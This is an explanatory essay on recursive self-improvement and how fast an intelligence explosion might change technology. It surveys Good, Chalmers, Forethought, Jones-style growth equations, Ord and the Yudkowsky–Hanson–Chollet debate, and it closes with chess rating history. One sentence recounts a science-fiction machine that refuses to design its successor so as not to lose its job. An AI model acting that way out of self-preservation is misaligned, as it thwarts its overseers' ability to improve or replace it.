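# AI that designs AI and robots, and how fast technology would then change

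## The idea of machines that design better machines

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps build better AI, which then contributes more to the AI that follows it. The process can involve software alone, or it can also include the chips that run the software and the robots and factories that could one day build them. In every version it is a feedback loop, because the output of each round becomes an input to the next. Some feedback loops speed up with each round and others fade after a few, so a loop alone does not determine how fast technology would change. Writers on the subject have disagreed about that speed for some sixty years.

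### Good's argument and the step it leaves open

The standard version of the idea comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people who quote the line often omit.

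Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had joked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth the cost. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though the doubling was a guess, and he thought Bowden had overlooked what would happen next. Good also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it.

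The argument requires that somebody build the first such machine, that it design machines better than people do, and that somebody use it for that purpose. The step must then repeat, which Good took for granted. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord makes the repetition explicit: a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

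In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) named three stages: AI of at least human level, AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++ (as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse). His premises are that AI will come and that AI+ and then AI++ will each follow soon after the stage before, unless disaster, unwillingness or deliberate prevention gets in the way. He has to assume that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, which a critic could deny. His timings are deliberately loose, allowing centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. Chalmers notes that Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

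The problem is in the last step, from AI+ to AI++. Good's premises imply that a machine can design a better machine, but they don't specify how much better. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 20% more capable than itself, that successor designs one 10% more capable, the next achieves 5%, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, but capability levels off about 46% above the first machine's, so there is no intelligence explosion.

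The gains may shrink because a better designer may face a harder design problem. The first machine's builders will have left some faults that are easy to find, and its successor starts from a design without them. The philosopher David Thorstad makes an objection of this kind using figures from computing. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. While hardware improved exponentially, performance on problems such as weather prediction and protein folding rose only linearly. This is decent evidence that adding more of one input brings smaller and smaller gains. It applies less directly to Good's machine, which could also change the programs and the research methods, and nobody has measured "design ability" on a scale that would show whether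 it rises linearly.

The argument makes an intelligence explosion conceivable but doesn't establish its size. That depends on whether the machines get better at designing faster than the designs get harder to improve.

### Linear growth, exponential growth and faster

A quantity that grows linearly increases by the same amount in every period. One that grows exponentially is multiplied by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time (the time it takes to double) stays fixed. When growth is faster than exponential, the doubling time keeps shrinking.

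The table below uses made-up numbers. Four quantities start at 1, and each takes two years to double for the first time. Each entry is the number of years from the start that a quantity takes to reach the level at the top of the column.

| Pattern of growth | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (adds 0.5 a year) | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 2,046 |
| Exponential (every doubling takes 2 years) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
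| Faster than exponential (doublings take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 … years) | 2 | 3 | 3.67 | 4.17 | 5.86 |
| Singular (each doubling takes half as long as the last) | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.996 |

The bottom row passes every finite level before year 4. Growth of this kind, which reaches infinity at a finite date in the mathematical model, is called singular growth. The row above it also speeds up without end, but never reaches infinity. The two rows agree for the first two doublings, so somebody who had watched only the first three years could not tell which of the two was under way.

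Chalmers calls the reasoning behind the bottom row a "speed explosion" and credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of a computer, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on. The argument assumes that thinking is the only part of the process that takes time, but a chip factory does not run faster because its engineers think faster. Ord's main point is that singular growth requires the generation time, the time for one trip round the loop, to shrink towards zero.

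Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, observes that frictions in finite systems usually slow growth well before that point, which produces an S-shaped curve. The practical questions are how steep the curve gets and how high it levels off, since a thousandfold gain in two years would be extraordinary even if growth then flattened.

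### Three loops and three explosions

Good wrote about "machines" in general. Present-day AI depends on programs, the design of chips and the number of chips, and different people improve each. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, therefore splits the cycle into three loops.

In the software loop, AI does the work of the researchers and engineers at AI companies. It develops better training methods, better training data and better ways of using a finished model. The improved AI then does more and better work on the same chips. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, though improvements made after a model's main training take much less time.

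The second loop is the chip-design loop, which Forethought calls "chip technology". AI takes over the intellectual work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. The same number of factories can then produce chips that do more calculations per second. AI trained on those chips is more capable and works on the next ones. Factories have to adopt the new technology and print a stock of chips before anyone benefits, which takes many months.

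The chip-production loop increases the *number* of chips. AI and robots mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the factories. The extra chips train better AI, which designs better robots, which build more factories. New chip factories take years to build, so this loop has the longest delay.

Forethought expects automation to come in the same order, with software first, chip technology second and chip production last. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies hold all the data they need on how their own staff do it. Chip technology is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and testing a new manufacturing method requires a physical experiment. Chip production needs robots that can do a huge variety of tasks, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI. This order seems right for each loop as a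 whole, but steps within a loop vary. For example, a new chip layout can sometimes go straight to the printers, while a new ASML machine cannot. Forethought also concedes that the choice of three loops is "somewhat arbitrary".

The types of explosion follow from how many loops it takes:

- A software intelligence explosion needs only the first loop. It could be the most sudden.
- An AI-technology intelligence explosion needs software and chip design together, with people still building the factories.
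- A full-stack intelligence explosion needs all three, and would probably start slowest.

A software loop too weak to explode alone does not rule out the other two.

By Forethought's test, the feedback is strong enough if doubling what goes into the loop more than doubles what comes out. The next doubling then has more than twice the resources to draw on and arrives sooner. This is Good's open step again, in a form that one can try to measure. Forethought puts the chance of passing the test at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software with chip design, and 90% for all three. It calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. They are best read as a ranking, in which a cycle that takes in more of the physical economy is more likely to accelerate but takes longer to get going.

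How far the technology can improve before reaching physical limits also matters. Forethought measures this in effective compute, or computing power with efficiency gains counted as if they were extra chips. It estimates that before reaching those limits, software could raise effective compute by about 12 factors of ten, chip design by about 6 more, and chip production by about 5 more with energy captured on Earth. With limits this high, a cycle of improvement could begin at the pace of 2020–2024 and still become very fast. Alternatively, a brief software explosion could come first and stall after about three factors of ten, and further AI progress would then have to wait for factories. Forethought finds both scenarios fairly plausible, along with a rapid one in which software gains are large enough to shorten the delays in chip design and production.

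Automating a job can raise the pace of progress once without making it keep rising. For example, a laboratory might become ten times as fast and then stay at that pace for years. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) distinguishes this initial speed-up from later acceleration. It cites estimates that software progress would initially speed up by 2 to 20 times, but calls them very speculative.

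### Robots that build robots and factories

Chip factories are a small part of industry, and they depend on mines, power stations, machine tools and construction equipment. Robots that could build a chip factory could presumably build all of these too, as well as more robots. That would create a wider loop, in which robots and factories produce more robots and factories.

Building robots with robots favours growth more than the research loops do. Doubling the number of researchers may well produce less than twice as many discoveries, because researchers duplicate one another's work and make the easy discoveries first. But Forethought points out that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as materials hold out. That alone gives exponential growth without any new inventions, and any improvement in the robots makes growth faster than exponential. Scarce minerals slow this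 growth, although Forethought argues that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity.

An industrial explosion is rapid, accelerating growth of physical production by this route. The term can mislead, because a loop can pass Forethought's test and still be slow. If a set of robots and factories took ten years to build an equivalent set, production would double every ten years.

### Two terms with several meanings

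Authors use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In the narrow sense, a program rewrites its own files with no human help. Ord uses the term broadly, for anything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the AI improves itself or builds a new system, and whether the gains explode or fizzle out. The broad sense is more useful because it lets us say that recursive self-improvement is happening without implying where it leads. It also makes that claim less exciting. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. They think the difference this time would be how much of the work AI does.

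"Intelligence explosion" also has more than one definition. Chalmers uses it to mean a rapid rise to superintelligence. Chan and colleagues define it by pace, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. A climb from AI+ to AI++ over twenty years would satisfy Chalmers's premises but be far too slow for Chan's definition. A burst that packed three years of progress into three months and then stopped would meet Chan's definition, though it might end far short of superintelligence. Chan's definition is the useful one here because the question is how fast technology would change.

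Self-sustaining acceleration is a related but weaker condition in which progress keeps speeding up while human labour, computing hardware and other outside inputs stay fixed. Chan and colleagues treat it as necessary for an explosion driven by software alone. It isn't sufficient, because progress could speed up very gradually. Neither condition requires singular growth.

### Parts of the cycle, and no whole

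Part of this cycle is already happening. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. AI also helps to design chips. But people still direct the research, and nobody has automated the full cycle of chip production. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues judged that the gains from automating AI research had not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though they thought newer systems were probably approaching it. Genewein and colleagues say that the automation of AI research "has only just begun".

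Nobody can time one complete round of the cycle and compare it with the next. The available evidence covers separate steps, and each kind has limits. A mathematical model shows what would follow if each round brought a given gain, but the size of that gain has to come from other evidence. Statistics on past research provide an estimate, though from decades when people did nearly all of the research. AI companies can observe AI working on AI today, but they choose what to count and publish. Outsiders can run controlled tests, usually on tasks much smaller than building a new model.

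## Mathematical models of a self-improving design cycle

Most current models of AI improving AI start from an equation in economist Charles Jones's 1995 paper *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Jones wanted to explain why a growing number of researchers had not made economies grow faster. With one substitution, his equation also describes AI that does its own research.

### Jones's equation

The equation gives the pace of technological progress:

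dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In models of AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, so doubling A halves the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. The left-hand side is the rate at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doing so makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers try the same ideas and all of them have to coordinate.

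The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0.5, the growth rate of efficiency halves by the time a team has raised efficiency fourfold. Efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

A laboratory can prevent this slowdown by hiring. To keep the growth rate steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. A then doubles r = λ/β times for every doubling of research effort, where r is the returns to research effort. (This holds for both current and cumulative effort, because they grow at the same rate when effort grows at a steady rate.) If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2.

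### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, C. When the programs become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is then L = CA, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Everything in front of A is now constant, so the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^p, where the growth exponent p is 1+λ−β. Growth is exponential if p is 1 and slower than exponential if p is below 1. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

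Both p and r = λ/β are above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so the two thresholds are the same. They amount to Forethought's test, with researchers as the input and efficiency as the output.

The ratio r and the exponent p are different numbers, but papers use the letter r for both. Ord uses it for the exponent, while Forethought uses it for the ratio. The two are related by p − 1 = β(r − 1), so if β is 0.5, a ratio of 1.2 corresponds to an exponent of 1.1. The table below uses made-up values, with λ fixed at 0.6. Its last column compares the doubling time after ten doublings, when efficiency has risen about a thousandfold, with the doubling time at the start.

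| β | Returns r = λ/β | Exponent p = 1+λ−β | Doubling time after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.0 | 1.30 | one eighth |
| 0.50 | 1.2 | 1.10 | one half |
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.00 | unchanged |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 2.8 times as long |

An r of 1.2 leads to infinity in the model, but halving the doubling time still requires a thousandfold improvement. So when r is near the threshold, "explosive" growth can look unremarkable for a long time.

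The substitution L = CA includes the number of researchers but not their intelligence. Ord says the model really describes a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also spend research time making itself more intelligent. That seems right if the rest of the model holds, but the model assumes that research can make use of any number of workers.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) disputes this assumption. With a constant λ, a laboratory could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. Better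 tools raise this limit. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes in parallel.

The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly than their number but faster than the technology improves, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it increase indefinitely.

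AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together. He still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he considers the usual forecasts of its timing incomplete because hardly anyone has measured how quickly the ceiling rises.

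### How long each round takes

The equation dA/dt = kA^p also treats improvement as continuous, as if research could use every small gain immediately. In practice, a system can't help with the next one until its own design and training are finished.

In Solomonoff's example, doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, until speed is infinite at year 4. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because training a new model takes that long. The first four doublings are unchanged, and the computers are 16 times as fast after 3.75 years. The fifth would have taken six weeks but now takes three months, as does every later doubling, so speed never becomes infinite.

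| Speed (start = 1) | Years, with no minimum | Years, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 64 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| 1,024 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 1,048,576 | 3.999996 | 7.75 |

The minimum removes the infinity and makes the rest of the curve a plain exponential. Even without a singularity, people would experience very rapid change. Speed now doubles every quarter, so it grows 16-fold each year, compared with about 41% a year at the start.

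Ord proves that, in the general case, singular growth requires two things. The lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit before some date, and the level of technology must rise without limit over those rounds.

Whether the cycle produces a singularity depends almost entirely on how quickly its rounds shorten. If they take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, they become as short as you like, but their total length still grows without limit. The technology would then never reach infinity, even if every round multiplied it by an enormous factor. If the rounds shorten slightly faster, so that round *n* takes 1/n^1.01 years, their total length is finite. Even gains that shrink from round to round can then produce a singularity, as long as they add up without limit.

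The roboticist Hans Moravec had already found this threshold in papers from 1999 and 2003, which Ord recounts. He asked how much faster each generation of computers has to be for Solomonoff's argument to work. Suppose the first round takes two years. If generation *n* is *n* times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and there is no singularity. If it is *n*² times as fast, they take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many rounds fit into about 3.3 years. Solomonoff had assumed that computing speed would keep doubling, which is much faster growth than is necessary for a singularity.

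The doubling time can fall towards zero even if the generation time stays fixed. Suppose every round takes three months, and the first round doubles the technology, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. The doubling time falls from three months to about 11 days within a year, and it keeps falling towards zero. The technology is still finite at every date, because only four rounds fit into each year.

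Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. In continuous models, this seems to be a special case. Equations of the form dA/dt = kA^p never produce it, because any p above 1 leads to infinity in a finite time. It does occur if dA/dt is proportional to A × log A, which could happen if each of A researchers became slightly more productive as their number grew. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred that formula to the ones with a singularity because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. If each round of design has a minimum length, however, all faster-than-exponential growth is of this kind, and Ord calls it the default.

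He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops already take only seconds, such as when an AI agent rewrites its own scaffold (the program that feeds it instructions and tools), but these improvements probably run out quickly if the underlying model doesn't change. Developing better training methods takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

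Ord therefore sketches an explosion in phases. AI capability begins by growing exponentially at the pace human researchers can manage. As AI takes over the work, rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. When the rounds can shrink no further, growth settles into a much steeper exponential, provided that each round of minimum length multiplies capability by a constant factor, which he finds plausible. If each round added only a constant amount, growth in this phase would be linear instead. Growth eventually flattens as the technology nears some limit, which might be physical, a lack of training data, or a weakness inherited from the first AI.

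Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar speed limit in a different way. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, by comparing the research productivity that an improvement feeds back with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If this number is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. Adding chips or staff speeds up this process, but an improvement cannot grow by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and two cycles a year, the advantage from an early improvement could grow at most 2.25-fold a year, no matter how much the laboratory spent.

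More spending does not change the reproduction number in Burtsev's basic model. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of an explosion, because a rich laboratory can move quickly with a reproduction number below 1. A loop with a reproduction number just above 1, meanwhile, may amplify so slowly that nobody notices.

### The links in the loop

The substitution L = CA leaves several steps implicit, since better algorithms have to produce more capable AI, and more capable AI has to produce better research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. Multiplying the elasticities of all the steps gives the strength of the feedback loop.

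Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and that 1% more capability makes algorithmic research go 0.9% faster. The loop then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Past discoveries can also directly help or hinder new ones. If 1% more efficiency directly makes research 0.4% faster, the total is 0.72 + 0.4 = 1.12. Because the total is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even with human labour and computing hardware fixed. If AI were only half as useful to researchers, the loop's strength would fall to 0.36 and the total to 0.76, and growth would slow down.

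In the Jones-type model, the direct elasticity is 1−β and the strength of the loop is λ. Their sum is the exponent p, so the threshold is the same as before. The new version lets researchers try to measure the links separately without knowing the exact formula for research. In a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a one-point gain on a capability index would have to raise research productivity by 15% to reach the threshold, and present-day AI falls short of that.

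Elasticities can also change as the technology improves. For example, running an AI model might involve two processes that use equal amounts of computation, only one of which AI is good at improving. Making that process 10 times as efficient makes the whole model about 1.8 times as efficient. Making it 100 times as efficient raises the total only to 1.98, and no further improvement to that process can take it past 2. Progress meets the condition for acceleration at first and then stalls, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". They think such spurts are likely, because AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others.

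Limited hardware can cause the same stall, because some algorithms help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm does nothing until there is enough computing power to use it. In that case, AI with a fixed stock of chips could discover excellent algorithms and benefit little from them.

A strong loop might also make AI better at only some things. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that make it useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into the loop, so AI could keep getting better at making AI programs efficient while remaining mediocre at, say, running a hospital. Such uneven progress seems most likely where a computer can check the answer, as in optimising code or proving theorems. The separation might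 not last, since a narrow system could discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field. Still, an acceleration inside AI companies would not automatically speed up technology in general.

### Joining software to hardware and the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors. Progress in one sector helps research in the others, and economic growth pays for more research in all of them.

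A simplified case with two sectors shows why the links between them matter. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7%, and that a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware research by the same amount. Each effect is below 1%, so each feedback loop would fade by itself. But suppose that a 1% improvement in either sector also speeds up research in the other by 0.4%. When both have improved by 1%, research in each goes 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1% faster, so progress in both accelerates.

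The economic loop works the same way. More capable AI earns money, which buys chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues note that this can happen inside a single company that spends its revenue on computing, long before AI visibly affects national output. But they expect these loops to be slower than the algorithmic one. Improvements can also spread between companies, and Burtsev shows that AI research as a whole can pass the threshold even if every individual laboratory is below it.

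In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The 5% figure suggests that hardware research would need only modest help from AI, but the simulation also assumes full automation of software research, which is a much larger assumption. If Ord is right about minimum generation times, growth could not literally become infinite at that point, though it could still be very fast.

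Davidson and colleagues also find that their result holds despite bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

### More AI researchers or better ones

In the Jones-type model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides research into tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power.

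Better efficiency alone can't raise research output indefinitely, because only people can do some of the tasks. Research needs every kind of task, and a surplus of one kind is a poor substitute for another. At Tadepalli's baseline value for how easily tasks substitute for one another, AI that could do half of them would raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. If it could do 90% of them, the limit would be about 370-fold. These limits allow an enormous increase in research, but it would keep accelerating only if AI kept taking over the remaining tasks.

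Better capability alone is not enough because the stock of chips is fixed. AI takes on more tasks with the same computing power, so each task gets less of it. A laboratory needs efficiency gains to increase the number of its AI researchers, much as the economy in Jones's model needed more people.

Each kind of progress thus has its own returns, which have to be above 1. With η for how strongly better technology raises efficiency, μ for how strongly it shrinks the human-only share of tasks, and σ for how easily tasks substitute for one another, the two conditions are:

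efficiency: λη/β > 1

capability: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The smaller of the two numbers eventually determines the pace. The efficiency condition is the earlier r in a different form. A σ close to 1 makes the capability condition's threshold easier to reach, because AI can then work around the tasks it can't do.

Unlike the usual argument, Tadepalli's model does not require research to be fully automated for progress to explode. Some human tasks always remain, but an explosion is still possible if their share shrinks fast enough. One can therefore look at how quickly AI is taking over research without waiting for full automation. When he drew the inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, which he considers a more robust result. The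 model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new systems, and either need could slow progress even when both conditions hold.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Chollet on the returns to intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about these returns well before economists began to model them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked how much more intelligence comes from reinvesting intelligence in making better minds, and he expected the returns to be strong.

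Part of his evidence comes from evolution. Over a few million years, the brains of human ancestors grew from about the size of a chimpanzee's to more than three times that. Natural selection did not become exponentially more powerful during this time, so each gain in intelligence does not seem to have required exponentially more searching than the one before. These gains also greatly expanded what our species could do, to the point of building spacecraft. Smarter brains did not make natural selection work any better, but an AI that improved AI design would become better at making further improvements.

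In an earlier post, *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that such a process would probably either fizzle or explode, because smooth, moderate growth would need returns that diminished at exactly the right rate. The Jones-type equation partly supports this, since steady exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1. But when p is close to 1, it can take a very long time to become clear whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, and a minimum generation time can make growth exponential again after a period of acceleration.

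The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008. In his post *Fund UberTool?*, he pointed out that people have always used tools to improve other tools. Sometimes a group of tools improves one another unusually fast, but these bursts usually run out. By his count, no more than three of these bursts in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. His favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out to use better computer tools to build still better ones. Engelbart's ideas were very successful, but his team did not race ahead of the rest of the world.

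Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse makes a programmer somewhat faster but does not improve the brain that does the difficult thinking. An AI that designs AI would improve the part that does the thinking. In the terms that Cunningham's group uses, one elasticity in Engelbart's loop was close to zero. This is a good answer about Engelbart, but it does not show that the elasticities for AI are large enough. Hanson also doubted that intelligence was a single thing that one project could improve. He thought progress would more likely come from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge spread across the economy. He did not rule out another jump in growth, and his own work considers one driven by machine intelligence, but he expected it to involve the whole economy rather than one laboratory.

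The AI researcher François Chollet made a different objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that science is already a self-improving system because its discoveries give scientists better tools. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, but he judged progress to be roughly linear, with physics advancing about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. In his view, whenever one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

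How strongly this counts against an explosion depends on what "linear" means. Suppose that the number of researchers doubles every 20 years and that r is 1.2. Technology then doubles 1.2 times every 20 years. Counted in doublings, progress is linear while effort grows exponentially, as Chollet observed, yet r is above the threshold. Ord warns that the choice of scale can make the same progress look linear or exponential. Chollet's case would be much stronger if science had been linear on a scale where twice the number meant twice the useful research labour, but nobody has such a scale for physics.

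Yudkowsky replied in 2017 that science so far has relied on human brains that stay much the same from one generation to the next. Even if science is linear, then, that is little evidence about a loop in which the researchers themselves improve. He gave Hanson the same answer, and it has the same gap here.

Chollet also argued that improving the brain alone would achieve little, because a brilliant mind also needs a body, an education and a civilisation's accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that a chimpanzee raised in the same surroundings as a human does not become a scientist, so the brain matters a great deal. Both points seem correct, and both are compatible with a loop in which better AI helps until it runs short of something else, such as experiments. Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about how soon that happens.

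### What a model can show without data

A model can expose a missing step in an argument, such as Good's unsupported assumption that gains would repeat. Models are equally useful for answering sceptics who think diminishing returns settle the matter, because p can be above 1 even when λ is below 1 and β is above 0.

A model without data can't provide a date. Its threshold depends on quantities such as λ and β, and a small error near the threshold reverses the long-run result. Even a good measurement would cover only the technology that has existed so far. Ord emphasises that a singularity depends on the entire future course of the loop, so strong returns today could be followed by weak ones, or the reverse. For example, if an AI measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would look like the start of a singularity under the usual equation. But if its monthly growth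 rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would grow faster than exponentially without ever reaching infinity.

A singularity in the model does not always mean unlimited technology, either. Ord gives the example of the average time a system runs before making a mistake. This average goes to infinity when the system becomes perfectly reliable at a particular kind of task, which would be impressive but need not make it good at other tasks.

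Researchers can use the models to decide what to measure. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, because a loop whose rounds have stopped getting shorter cannot be heading for a singularity. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The point at which extra agents stopped helping would directly measure how much research can happen in parallel. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether that limit was rising.

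## Human and computer progress in chess

Modeling a self-improving design cycle requires measurements of how fast machines improve, and chess has one of the longest records. Programs have played complete games under the same rules as people since the 1950s, and each program can be given a numerical rating based on its results. Human programmers and faster chips produced nearly all of the improvement, so the record mostly shows how much progress people made through decades of growing computing power and new programming ideas, rather than how fast machines can improve other machines.

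### What an Elo rating measures

Chess officials rate players with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. An Elo rating means nothing on its own. The gap between two ratings predicts the score when the players meet, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point. A player who is *d* points ahead should on average take this share of the points:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The odds, meaning the points won for every point lost, are 10^(d/400).

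| Rating gap | Expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 1.33 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.78 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 |
| 665 | 98% | 46 |

A program that gains 50 rating points a year multiplies its odds against an opponent of fixed strength by about 1.33 every year. If the two start level, after eight years the program scores ten points for every one its opponent scores.

Only the gaps between ratings count, so if a group of players never played anyone outside the group, adding 500 points to all their ratings would not change any predictions. This makes it hard to compare people with chess programs, usually called engines, because the two groups now play few serious games against each other. The World Chess Federation, FIDE, rates people on their games against other people, while engine lists rate programs on games against other programs, with time limits and computers that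 the organisers choose. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) traces the history of computer chess using games between computers and people up to 2006, then switches to championships among computers because the machines had become too strong for people.

Ratings on engine lists can also shift when no program has changed. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that the top engines on one list all lost around 200 points at the start of 2012. The previous year's software was still available, so the organisers had probably changed their method.

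### Ratings from the 1960s to the 2020s

The table below compares human and machine ratings. The machine ratings before 1997 are approximate and use the US Chess Federation's scale, which usually runs a little higher than FIDE's. The two most recent machine ratings come from different engine lists.

| Year | Player | Machine rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack VI, the first program to enter a human tournament | 1,400–1,600 | |
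| 1972 | Bobby Fischer | | 2,785 |
| 1983 | Belle, the first machine to earn a US master's rating | 2,250 | |
| 1988 | Deep Thought, the first of grandmaster strength | 2,550 | |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | about 2,700 | |
| 1999 | Garry Kasparov | | 2,851 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3,202 | |
| 2014 | Magnus Carlsen | | 2,882 |
| 2021 | Stockfish | 3,547 | |

Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, played too few games to earn an official rating, so the 2,700 is an estimate from Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. It may be too low, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, 3½ to 2½. That score would put it about 58 points above him, though six games are very weak evidence.

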